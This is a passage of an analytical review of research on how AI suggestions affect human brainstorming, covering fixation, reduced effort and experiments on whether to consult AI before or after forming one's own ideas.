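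In their second experiment, Kohn and Smith controlled which ideas participants saw. Each participant had one partner, who was secretly working for the researchers and sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories. According to a summary quoted in Mequoda's *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm*, people who saw many of these ideas produced ideas that were less novel and covered fewer categories, and they rarely reached the uncommon categories that the partner hadn't mentioned. Their total number of ideas didn't change significantly, because they came up with more ideas in each category they did consider.

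It is less clear whether a break helps. Mequoda reports that five minutes on an unrelated task ended the fixation, but Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

### When examples help

Two later experiments with human-made examples complicate the case against seeing ideas early. In *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (2014), Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer also asked people to draw creatures for an alien planet, and varied when the examples appeared. Seeing examples early made the drawings more creative, and seeing them repeatedly during the session increased creativity further. Seeing them late made the drawings more like the examples but no more creative.

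Siangliulue and colleagues got a different result in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas* (2015). People produced the most ideas when they were shown examples just as they seemed to have run out of ideas. The ideas that raters found most novel came from people who asked for examples themselves. People who were shown examples at regular intervals, regardless of what they were doing, produced fewer ideas than people who saw no examples.

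Like Smith and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues found that examples increased conformity, but they also found that a drawing can borrow features and still get a higher rating. SIAM explains much of why timing matters. Examples can help someone who is stuck or hasn't started, because there is no productive search to disrupt. Examples that arrive on a fixed schedule will sometimes interrupt a productive search.

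The content of the examples also matters. Kohn and Smith chose typical ideas from common categories, which were unlikely to lead anyone to new ideas. *The effects of individual cognitive ability and idea stimulation* (2006) found that good suggestions could improve the performance of people with high cognitive ability and poor suggestions could reduce it. People with low cognitive ability did poorly with either kind.

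On this account, an AI-first session should often produce well-rated work, because the chatbot's ideas are competent and arrive before the person has a train of thought to interrupt. But the person would lose ideas from the areas where they would otherwise have started, like the organiser's ideas about the shops. Neither experiment measured that loss. Experiments that vary when people see a language model's ideas come closer to testing it.

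### Designers with an AI image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) applied the classic method to generative AI in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. In 2023 they asked 60 people with some visual design experience, few of them professionals, to sketch as many avatars as they could in 20 minutes for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, a cute robot with 14 features that raters could look for in the sketches. Twenty people then worked unaided, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, which makes pictures from written descriptions called prompts.

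The fixation score was the share of the robot's 14 features that reappeared in a sketch. Fluency was the number of sketches. For variety, two raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs, and participants scored higher if their sketches fell into more clusters. A sketch counted as original if few other participants had drawn anything in its cluster.

The researchers used Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability that each tool made a score worse, compared with working unaided. The last two figures for Google Images follow from the odds they published.

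| Effect compared with working unaided | Midjourney | Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| More fixation on the example | over 99% | 98% |
| Fewer sketches | 76% | 98% |
| Less variety | 86% | 92% |
| Less originality | 97% | 80% |

The evidence on fixation is strong. People working unaided included an estimated 3.3 of the robot's features per sketch, compared with about 4.6 for those using Google Images and 4.9 for those using Midjourney. The evidence that AI reduced the number and variety of sketches is much weaker. Originality probably did fall, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible.

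They nevertheless conclude that AI was worse than image search on all four measures, and Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) repeat this claim in *Inkspire*. The estimates don't support it, since image search reduced the number and variety of sketches more than AI did. Much of the loss also came from participants spending less time sketching, because Midjourney was slow. Once the researchers accounted for sketching time, AI had no clear effect on the number of sketches.

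Prompts, interviews and sketches suggest that people became fixated at three points, starting when they wrote their prompts. Of the 117 prompts, 52 used at least one word from the written brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Some people said they took words from the brief because they were stuck. The average prompt was 3.5 words long, so one borrowed word could make up a good part of it.

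Midjourney then turned these prompts into pictures that resembled the example. Of the 468 images it made, 206 showed humanoid robots. Participants who added "intelligent" or "kind" to "chatbot" got similar images.

Finally, people drew what they saw, and one described copying an image and then tweaking it a little. Sketches tended to include more of the example's features when the latest images had more of them, with a correlation of 0.56 across 82 sketches. This could be partly or wholly because someone already thinking of robots would both ask for robots and draw them, but the interviews make it more likely that the images played a part.

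Some participants moved away from the example robot but then fixated on something else. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face and then made further versions that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. The researchers call this shift from the original example to the AI's images "fixation displacement". The standard score doesn't detect this shift, because a goddess shares few features with a robot. Not everyone who used the tool became fixated, however. Another participant went from dragons to a robot Einstein and ended with an abstract design unlike the example.

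The experiment involved an old tool, inexperienced users and a short session. Everyone had already seen the example robot, so the experiment mainly tested whether AI would help people move away from that example, and it usually didn't. The experiment didn't compare AI-first with human-first work.

Later studies with other tools have had mixed results. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) had 96 students brainstorm digital projects in small groups for 15 minutes. In some groups, GPT-4o added ideas meant to counteract fixation. Its ideas were more original than the students', but students who saw them produced fewer and less original ideas themselves. This seems to support fixation with a text model, but the result is uncertain because there were only 23 groups, each with its own project, and each version of the exercise took place in a separate classroom.

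Lin and colleagues review other conflicting results. In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT to think of ways to protect an egg dropped from ten metres had more ideas but stayed fixated on particular solutions. In another, people found a tool that combined language models with image generators more inspiring than search but valued its ideas less. Seven professional car designers told Lin and colleagues that AI images look "too complete" to build on, so the team tried turning the images back into rough sketches.

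The problem does not seem unique to AI. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* reports that pooled ideas from people without internet access tended to be more diverse and novel than those from people who could search online.

### Language models fixate too

A chatbot's ideas can also become more alike as its list gets longer. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. If its first idea for a fitness product is a gadget that tracks progress, it becomes more likely to suggest other tracking gadgets. The effect resembles human fixation, though the mechanism is different.

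*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* measured the effect by having 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. The researchers sorted every idea into 28 categories covering the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took. Each further idea added an average of 1.020 new categories for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o.

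Each idea could add at most three new categories, but that is a harsh standard because even unrelated ideas sometimes share a category. If all categories were equally likely and each idea were independent of the last, an idea would add about 1.75 on average. Some categories are more popular than others, so fixation doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. Still, a list of ten ideas covers only around a dozen of the 28 categories. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, for example, count as two ideas, but both may amount to exercise equipment with sensors and an app.

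Giving GPT-4o an ordinary person's point of view, such as that of a retired politician, made different sessions less alike but narrowed the range of ideas within each one, to 0.875 new categories per idea. The figure rose to 1.354 when the model planned first, writing short titles and revising them to be bolder and more distinct before writing out the ideas in full. Writing all ten ideas together in this version might have helped, but planning also reduced fixation when the model wrote them one at a time. People who followed a similar procedure scored 1.035, no better than people who hadn't.

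The newer model gpt-5.6-sol was no less prone to fixation within a session. A user who asks for ten ideas may therefore get ten variations on a few themes, much like the typical ideas that Kohn and Smith's partner sent through the chat window. Asking for ten more in the same conversation adds to the text already steering the model. Starting a new conversation removes that text, but the new list will probably begin with similar ideas, because the model's first ideas vary so little between sessions.

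## Reduced effort: why people stop generating once ideas are supplied

People who read a chatbot's list may come up with fewer ideas because they already have a usable list and so search less. This differs from fixation, in which people keep searching but in the wrong place. In Nijstad and Stroebe's model of idea search, people give up after too many failed attempts to find something new. People with ten ideas already on the screen may give up after one failed attempt.

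If the chatbot has fixed the coastal-town organiser's attention on contests and clean-ups, another ten minutes of thinking may only bring her more contests. If she has merely stopped thinking, those ten minutes could still lead her to the trawler display, but she would need a reason to start again.

### Offloading and loafing

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It is often sensible, but its effect on brainstorming depends on which work a person hands over. People still generate their own ideas if they only ask a chatbot to sort them, but not if they ask it for ten ideas.

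Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when working with others. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes two conditions that encourage it. People loaf when their effort seems dispensable, meaning it would make little difference, and when they feel less responsible because others share the task. Diehl and Stroebe found that loafing explained little of the shortfall in their brainstorming groups, but their participants were students working with other students, who couldn't produce ideas as quickly as generative AI can.

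Loafing with a chatbot also differs morally from loafing with colleagues, because nobody else has to do the extra work. Some researchers call it "smart loafing" when people reduce their effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently.

### When another idea no longer seems worth the effort

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a good list can lead a sensible person to stop. Suppose the organiser needs one campaign and scores ideas from 0 to 10. Her next idea is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, and the best idea she has so far scores *b*. Her next idea has a (10 − *b*)/10 chance of beating it, and if it does, it will be better by (10 − *b*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives:

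**expected gain from one more idea = (10 − *b*)²/20**

If her best idea scores 5, another idea would raise her best score by 1.25 points on average. If the chatbot has already given her an 8, another idea would raise it by only 0.2. Suppose another idea is worth the effort to her only if it adds at least half a point on average. She should keep going in the first case and stop in the second, although she is equally able to think of ideas in both.

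If the council wants a range of proposals, an idea that scores 6 may still be worth having because it covers something the list lacks. She may also underrate her own next idea, or forget that other towns are getting similar lists from the same chatbot. In any of these cases, she could stop too early even though stopping seemed reasonable.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, suggests a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which repeated delegation may gradually change how much effort feels worthwhile, and any resulting loss of skill would make the next delegation more attractive. This cycle is a hypothesis drawn from the findings. The study did find that responsible use didn't automatically come with seniority or experience of AI.

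### Telling less searching from narrower searching

Fixation and reduced effort leave different traces in a person's own ideas, once the researcher has removed everything that came from the AI.

| | Fixation | Reduced effort |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking for ideas | About the same as alone | Shorter |
| Number of own ideas | Often about the same | Lower |
| Range of own ideas | Narrower than in an unaided list of equal length | Similar to an unaided list that stopped early |
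| Effect of paying for each further idea | More ideas on the same themes | More ideas on new themes |

Kohn and Smith's results fit the fixation column, because people who saw many typical ideas produced about as many of their own but in fewer categories. Paying participants would distinguish reduced effort from fixation better than counting ideas, because it restores the reward for thinking without removing the AI's ideas from memory. People who had only stopped trying should then start to catch up with those working alone.

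Researchers also have to allow for reading time. Someone who spends four of ten minutes reading suggestions has only six left for thinking, and may write fewer ideas without being fixated or lazy. Researchers could deal with this by stopping the clock while people read. The experiments that follow used neither payment per idea nor a stopped clock, so they can only make one explanation more likely than another.

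### Stimulation against loafing

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* considered two opposing predictions. AI ideas might stimulate people to think of more ideas themselves, or people might leave the work to the AI. The researchers expected the stimulating effect to be stronger.

Researchers randomly assigned 75 people, nearly all informatics students, to brainstorm alone or with AI for ten minutes on how to reduce food waste. Those with AI could click one button to get three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5 and another to copy an idea onto their own list. They had to ask for ideas at least once but could choose when, so the AI group included both AI-first and human-first work. Afterwards everyone picked their four best ideas, and five judges who didn't know which group an idea came from rated them for novelty and value on seven-point scales.

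| Measure | Alone | With AI, own ideas only | With AI, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas (median) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Categories covered (median) | 3 | No significant difference from alone | 5 |
| Novelty of best ideas (mean) | 2.88 | No significant difference from alone | 3.40 |
| Value of best ideas (median) | 4.43 | No significant difference from alone | 4.90 |

People with AI ended up with longer, broader and better lists, but they contributed fewer ideas of their own, four instead of five. That drop was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the true drop could be quite different. The lists seem to have improved mainly because they included the AI's ideas, since the people's own ideas were no better than those of people working alone.

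The results look more like reduced effort than fixation, because people had fewer ideas but didn't cover significantly fewer categories. With so few participants, though, a moderate drop in the number of categories could have gone undetected. Some participants also described something like fixation, such as feeling that the AI had set the direction of their thinking.

Others described loafing. One wrote, "I became lazy", and another saw no need to make an effort while the AI was available. Participants in Qin and colleagues' timing experiment also spoke of laziness and lost autonomy. None of the 37 people with AI felt fully responsible for the long list, though no other person had worked on it. Those who contributed a larger share of the ideas felt more responsible, with a correlation of 0.71.

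Reading time may explain much of the drop. These 37 people pressed the button 206 times in total, so each had an average of almost 17 AI ideas to read in ten minutes. Those who pressed it more wrote fewer ideas themselves. Reading could have taken up their time, they could have stopped trying, or people who were short of ideas could have asked for more help.

The two groups also reported similar mental workload on a questionnaire that included scales for effort and mental demand. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* therefore proposes that effort shifted from generating ideas to judging them. One participant described it as more of a reading task than a brainstorm.

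People who felt more stimulated by the AI didn't write significantly more ideas of their own, or better ones. But their lists were longer and broader when the AI's ideas were included, so they may have been crediting themselves with ideas they had copied.

### Why people accept a finished answer

Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, watched people make this choice while they programmed. Twenty students, mostly postgraduates, each solved two problems with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and two without it, thinking aloud, and gave interviews afterwards. The researchers recorded how long the students spent on each stage and when they had an "aha" moment, counting only moments that both the participant and a researcher confirmed.

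With Copilot, people spent significantly less time generating ideas and had fewer of these moments, but their programs worked more often. Of 40 solutions in each condition, 32 were correct with Copilot and 18 without, and 35 ran without errors compared with 19. The unaided condition was unusually hard because participants couldn't look anything up online, so some of the gap reflects forgotten syntax. It would probably have been smaller if the unaided programmers had had a manual.

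The interviews suggest several reasons people accepted the AI's answer. One participant felt a pull to "just give up and ask for an answer", which he called the path of least resistance. Another had a creative idea of her own but decided that carrying it out would be too much work, and the AI gave her an easy way to avoid developing it.

Participants also complained that Copilot returned complete solutions when they had asked only for help with brainstorming. Several found it harder to reshape such a solution into what they had in mind than to accept it. A complete answer can therefore make further thinking both less useful and harder. A polished ten-point campaign plan might discourage the organiser more than ten rough phrases would.

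People may put in less effort simply because AI is available. The participant who spoke of the path of least resistance said he could think better when he knew he had no AI to fall back on. If that is common, people in a human-first session may hold back during the unaided period because they know help is coming. Researchers would miss this effect if they compared only human-first and AI-first work, so they would also need a group who didn't expect any AI.

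### Better work, less enjoyment

Thinking of ideas takes effort, but people often enjoy it. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, measured both students' work and their experience of doing it. They gave 225 students at British universities ten minutes to write about 100 words on uses for a printer that could print anything in 2097. They randomly assigned the students to use ChatGPT or work without it. A language model counted the different uses and the categories they covered, and its counts agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 40 answers.

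Overall, students with ChatGPT listed more uses in more categories, made fewer writing errors and finished sooner. Non-native English speakers gained the most. Students also rated creative writing before and after the task on five-point scales. Those who had used ChatGPT found it less effortful and less difficult than they had expected, but they enjoyed it less and valued it less. Among students who worked without ChatGPT, these ratings barely changed.

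The pattern didn't hold for everyone. The 53 native English speakers who had already used ChatGPT finished faster with it, but their work was not significantly better and their feelings about the task did not change. The loss of enjoyment was also less consistent than the drop in effort, and in two of the other three groups it was not significant on at least one test. Novelty may explain part of the result, because experienced users already knew what working with ChatGPT was like.

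About a quarter of the students who had ChatGPT relied on it entirely, and they scored highest. Those who edited its answer or went back and forth with it scored lower, though still above those who worked without it. The students chose how to work with ChatGPT, so these differences may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. Still, a student who wanted a high score had little reason to add anything to ChatGPT's answer, because the scoring rewarded clean prose and the number of uses listed, with no extra credit for a use that nobody else had thought of.

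Mei and colleagues told one group to use ChatGPT and told everyone to work quickly, so the experiment doesn't show that students would choose to stop thinking. It does suggest how reduced effort could persist. If thinking is less enjoyable once AI has done part of it, people have one less reason to do it next time. A single ten-minute task can't show whether that happens.

### Brain activity during essay writing

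The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), measured people's brain activity as well as their work. It randomly divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine but no AI, and the third with no tools. Each person wrote one essay in each of three sessions, with 20 minutes per essay and a choice of topics, such as whether having too many options is a problem.

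Kosmyna and colleagues recorded participants' brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They estimated connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. They report that connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, intermediate in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. They interpret this as a sign that people engaged less when they had more outside help.

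After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups. Everyone knew to expect the question in later sessions, and only four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly after the second session and six after the third, compared with two people in each of the other groups both times. This suggests that the first result depended largely on how closely people had attended to their text, and that they could attend more closely when they had a reason to.

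#### The last session

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the researchers gave ChatGPT to the nine who had always written unaided and took it away from the nine who had always used it. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about.

People who received ChatGPT after writing three unaided essays showed higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in its first three sessions. This result comes closest to supporting human-first work, because these people already had their own thoughts on the topic before they used the AI. But they had formed those thoughts in an earlier session and were using ChatGPT for the first time in the study.

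The people who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided showed lower brain connectivity than the unaided group had in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as under-engagement and link it to "cognitive debt", the idea that relying on AI now impairs thinking later. However, these participants were writing their first unaided essay of the study, and their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's in its first session. Teachers also scored their essays well.

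The evidence of a difference is somewhat clearer for memory of the earlier work. All nine people who had written unaided recognised the three topics they had written about, compared with three of the nine former ChatGPT users.

The quotation results are harder to use because, as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the paper's results and discussion give opposite accounts of which group quoted better. In the detailed results, seven of the nine people now writing unaided quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. If those results are right, poor recall came from using ChatGPT in that session, and former users recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves. If the discussion is right, earlier ChatGPT use had a lingering effect, and thinking alone first protected people's memory when they later used AI. The two accounts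 have nearly opposite implications for whether people should work alone or with AI first.

#### What the critics say

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the paper mentions up to 1,000 statistical tests but doesn't make clear how the researchers corrected for running so many. With enough tests, some differences will look significant by chance.

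Their more basic objection is to the brain measure. The paper counts a connection as significant when it is stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload.

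The fourth session also lacked a group that kept the same tool while returning to a familiar topic, so the effect of changing tools can't be separated from the effect of practice. Stanković and colleagues add that search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit the claim that more outside help brings more cognitive debt.

The biggest limitation for brainstorming is that the task didn't separate idea generation from writing, as the researchers acknowledge on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Lower connectivity could mean that people had fewer ideas, or only that ChatGPT had saved them from composing sentences. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to report that AI makes people "dumber". The study supports the narrower conclusion that people who wrote with ChatGPT often paid less attention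 to the text they produced.

### Where the saved effort goes

People who generate less may use the time to choose and improve ideas. A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in collaboration with Microsoft, asked knowledge workers about their critical thinking when they used generative AI. According to Mei and colleagues, respondents with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, describe the same survey as showing a shift from active analysis towards managing and integrating AI output.

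Lee and colleagues don't regard this as simply a loss, because workers still had to set goals, refine their requests and check the results. Someone who uses an AI answer unchanged may have thought carefully about it first.

The survey measured how much critical thinking people believed they had done, which may differ from how much they did. People may not notice a judgement they make quickly, and they may mistake the ease of reading a fluent answer for having thought it through. Impressions can also differ from output, as in the food-waste experiment, where people felt inspired without producing more. The link with confidence could run in either direction, since trust in AI may make people think less, or people may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought.

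Shifting effort from generating ideas to selecting them could help brainstorming, because people are often bad at selection. In Girotra and colleagues' study, the ideas that groups picked as their best were barely better than their average idea, so spending more time choosing might have helped. In the food-waste experiment, 30 of the 37 people with AI thought a mix of generating and curating would work best. But people can only select ideas that are on the list, so if the organiser stops generating before she thinks of the trawler display, she can't choose it.

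Handing over a different part of the work avoids this problem. Saghi and colleagues sorted their programmers by how they used Copilot:

| Main use of Copilot | People | "Aha" moments in total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the programmer's own ideas | 8 | 49 | 6.1 |
| Generating and carrying out the solution | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Helping at every stage | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

The remaining four mainly used Copilot to check and debug their own solutions. The programmers who came up with the ideas themselves and had Copilot type the code had by far the most moments of insight. One said this got the mundane work out of the way so he could keep thinking. But the programmers chose how to use Copilot, and those with plenty of ideas may have been the ones who wanted to come up with them themselves. Saghi and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis for future experiments.

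A field experiment suggests that people's habits of thinking affect what they do with the effort AI saves them. Rice Business' *Who Gets the Most Out of Generative AI?* describes how Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm. A randomly chosen group received ChatGPT accounts and examples of how to use ChatGPT, while the rest worked as before. Supervisors who didn't know the study's design or purpose rated the creativity of the employees' work. Outside reviewers also scored answers to a question about protecting privacy in the digital workplace.

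Employees with ChatGPT produced more creative ideas, but only if they used metacognitive strategies, such as planning their work, checking whether their approach was working and changing it when necessary. The researchers think AI can free up mental resources by supplying information, making it easier to switch between tasks and allowing moments of rest. Employees who monitored their own thinking apparently made better use of those resources.

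This is stronger evidence about real work than a ten-minute task can provide, and it counts against the view that AI always makes people less creative by reducing their effort. It is weaker evidence about how to help everyone else. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned access to ChatGPT but measured metacognition with a questionnaire at the end of the week, so employees who reported more planning may also have been more motivated or skilled. Rice Business recommends training in these strategies, but the experiment didn't test any training. A follow-up could give everyone ChatGPT and randomly choose who receives the training.

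## Experiments on AI before versus after a person's own ideas

Fixation and reduced effort are both reasons to expect people to lose ideas by reading AI suggestions first. But most of the AI experiments described so far compared people who had AI with people who didn't. To test whether order matters, researchers have to give everyone the same AI and vary only when they use it. Researchers did roughly that in at least four experiments from 2025 and 2026, and the results conflict on which order is better.

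### Three ideas before the AI opens

Qin and colleagues asked 60 people to list arguments for one of two claims: that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions, or that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. The arguments had to be logical but didn't have to be factually correct. Everyone first spent five minutes practising with GPT-4 on another topic. The researchers then randomly assigned 30 people to use GPT-4 before coming up with their own ideas and 30 to use it after. The human-first group couldn't open GPT-4 until they had saved three ideas of their own. Ready-made prompts each asked GPT-4 for four ideas of up to 50 words, and people could edit them or write their own.

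Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least that large if order had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The last five rows come from a questionnaire with seven-point scales.

| Average | AI-first | Human-first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.87 | 5.57 | 0.063 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.899 | 0.648 | 0.006 |
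| Creative self-efficacy | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.018 |
| Autonomy | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.007 |
| Ownership | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.001 |
| Credit to oneself | 3.37 | 4.27 | 0.029 |
| Credit to the AI | 5.37 | 4.23 | 0.007 |

Individual diversity, measured with text embeddings, didn't differ significantly (p = 0.189). The sign of the test statistic suggests that the AI-first lists were, if anything, slightly more varied.

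The difference in the number of ideas may come from the form participants filled in. It opened with three empty fields, and the task asked for at least three ideas. AI-first participants could fill the three fields and stop, as one of them did after reading nine AI suggestions. Human-first participants had already filled the fields by the time the AI became available, so any idea they added took them past three. The AI-first average of 3.87 is not far above the minimum, while human-first participants added no more than about 2.6 ideas each, on average, after their first three.

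The count also includes every distinct idea on a list, whether it came from the person or the AI, so it doesn't measure how many ideas people had themselves. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from no difference to about 3.5 extra ideas for the human-first group. An experiment with 30 people per group would detect a true difference of the observed size slightly less than half the time.

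#### How the overlap score works

The overlap result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. For each idea a person submitted, Qin and colleagues calculated its similarity to every AI suggestion that person had received. They treated these similarities as a vector and took its length, then averaged the lengths across the person's ideas. For an idea with similarities *s*₁ to *s*ₙ to the *n* suggestions, the score is:

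**overlap = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)**

This score grows with the number of suggestions, even if the idea is no closer to any of them. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores √(4 × 0.09), or 0.6. With the same similarity to each of nine suggestions, it would score 0.9.

Even with the same typical similarity in both groups, the whole gap would appear if AI-first participants had received about 1.9 times as many suggestions, such as eight instead of four, or one extra press of the button. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions each group received. The researchers got a similar result with text embeddings, but they used the same formula, so we still can't tell whether the number of suggestions explains the gap. Averaging the similarities, or using only the highest one, would answer that question.

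The paper also gives the test statistic for overlap as *t* = 4.778, but the averages and spreads imply about 2.89. The lower figure fits the reported p-value and effect size, so 4.778 looks like a misprint that doesn't affect the conclusion.

Human-first participants wrote at least three ideas before the AI could influence them, so the design intentionally builds in some difference in overlap. Their lower overlap score therefore doesn't show whether they were any more independent once they had access to the AI. A separate score for the ideas they wrote after that point would be more informative.

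*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tests a writing tool that unlocks AI text once the writer has engaged with the task. It cites Qin and colleagues' experiment as evidence that thinking first led to more original ideas. But Qin and colleagues inferred originality from low overlap with the AI's ideas, without having anyone rate it, so a dull argument counts as original if GPT-4 didn't mention it.

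### Ownership, autonomy and confidence

Creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can produce creative ideas, fell from 5.09 before the task to 4.63 afterwards in the AI-first group, but only from 5.36 to 5.30 in the human-first group. The groups already differed by 0.27 before the task, so only about 0.4 of the final gap of 0.67 arose during it.

Autonomy meant how much people felt in control of the writing, measured by two questions about whether the AI had assisted them or they had assisted the AI. People who had just written three ideas alone had good reason to say that the AI had assisted them, so their higher score partly reflects what happened rather than a separate psychological benefit.

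In written comments, 15 people across both groups connected the AI with laziness or lower confidence, while 13 said it had helped them find or develop ideas. One AI-first participant felt there was "no point in putting in the thought, time, or work". Another said the AI's ideas resembled ones they already had in mind, which made it hard to think of anything more creative. This person may have lost few ideas, but still lost the sense of having contributed them. In the human-first group, nine people described feeling in charge, and one said most of the ideas "originated from me".

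Other people also seem to give more credit to those who think before using AI. In *Better Late Than Early*, a set of 12 experiments with 5,272 people, observers judged creators as less creative when they used AI recommendations at the beginning of their work rather than at the end. The coastal-town organiser might gain more credit by consulting the chatbot late, even if her campaign plan were no better.

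#### The proposed chain of causes

To explain their results, Qin and colleagues used a mediation model, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through variables in between. In their model, using AI later increases autonomy, which increases ownership, which increases creative self-efficacy, which increases the number of ideas. Each link was significant, and they conclude that autonomy and ownership fully account for the improvement in people's ideas.

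The model's own estimates don't support that conclusion. Human-first participants submitted 1.70 more ideas on average, and 1.56 of that difference remains as a direct effect of timing after the model accounts for autonomy, ownership and self-efficacy. The indirect effects through these three feelings total only about 0.14 ideas, because the negative estimates for autonomy and ownership largely cancel the positive one for self-efficacy. Almost all of the difference in overlap is also a direct effect of timing.

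Larger estimates wouldn't have established cause either. The researchers randomly assigned only the timing, not people's feelings, which they measured after the task. Someone who has just written eight arguments may feel more creative and confident because of them. Skill at arguing could also have increased both confidence and the number of ideas. Asking about feelings halfway through would help with the first problem but not the second. A better test would change autonomy directly, for example by letting some AI-first participants choose which parts of the problem the AI could address, and then check whether they had more ideas.

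### Fixed suggestions in the first or second round

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how AI suggestions influence ideas over several rounds of work. They prepared two or three GPT-4 suggestions for reducing plastic pollution in cities and showed them at different times, which avoided the problem of people requesting different amounts of AI content.

The 247 participants proposed solutions in two rounds of five to seven minutes, writing at least 50 words each time. In the second round, they could refine their proposals, expand them or start again. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 49 or 50:

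- two AI-first groups, which saw the suggestions at the start of the first round
- two human-first groups, which worked alone in the first round and saw the suggestions at the start of the second
- a control group, which never saw them

In each pair, one group saw the heading "AI-generated ideas" and the other saw "Ideas from others".

Three experts rated the final proposals for novelty, usefulness and originality on seven-point scales. Both AI-first groups scored higher than the human-first groups, which scored higher than the control group. The AI-first group with labelled suggestions scored highest, at 6.01 versus 4.94 for the control group. Its proposals were the closest to the AI's text, with an average embedding distance of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for people who never saw that text.

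This is good evidence that early AI can improve a proposal. It is less clear that the AI made people more original, because the groups differed on novelty and usefulness but not on originality. This pattern is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the experts were supposed to distinguish novelty from originality. The AI's suggestions had scored 5.3 for creativity in advance, above the control group's final average. Different people may have given the two sets of ratings, but building on the suggestions was probably an easy way to get a higher score.

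The AI-first groups also had two rounds to work with the suggestions, while the human-first groups had one. The published gains allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. The labelled AI-first group improved by 0.17 in the second round, so it stood at about 5.84 after the first. The control group improved by 0.14, from about 4.80. If the human-first groups started level with the control group, the one that improved most, by 0.88, finished at about 5.7. The two orders may therefore have been only 0.1 or 0.2 points apart after one round with the suggestions.

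#### A turn towards the AI

Fan and colleagues found that people in the human-first groups moved closer to the AI's suggestions after seeing them, with the measured distance falling by as much as 0.23. They nevertheless describe this change as a "pivot" that encouraged more divergent thinking.

The 99 people with labelled suggestions finished at an average distance of 0.61 from the AI's text. The 49 of them in the AI-first group averaged 0.59, so the 50 in the human-first group must have averaged about 0.63. The human-first group had spent a whole round thinking alone, yet finished almost as close to the AI's text as people who had read it from the beginning.

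Changing direction may still have been useful. One participant who came up with ideas before using AI was "already set on a certain path" before noticing "an entirely different angle". But the new angle came from the AI, and the researchers didn't measure whether people's own ideas became more varied or which first-round ideas people kept.

The label seems to have mattered more than the order for how closely people followed the AI. People who saw the "AI-generated" heading felt more influenced than those who didn't, at 5.36 compared with 4.39 on a seven-point scale. They also stayed closer to the suggestions, with an average distance of 0.61 compared with 0.73. That difference is about three times the estimated gap between the two labelled groups. Even without the label, 64% of people suspected the suggestions came from AI. One interviewee said the label made them "both more curious and more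 critical", but people who saw it evidently still used the suggestions.

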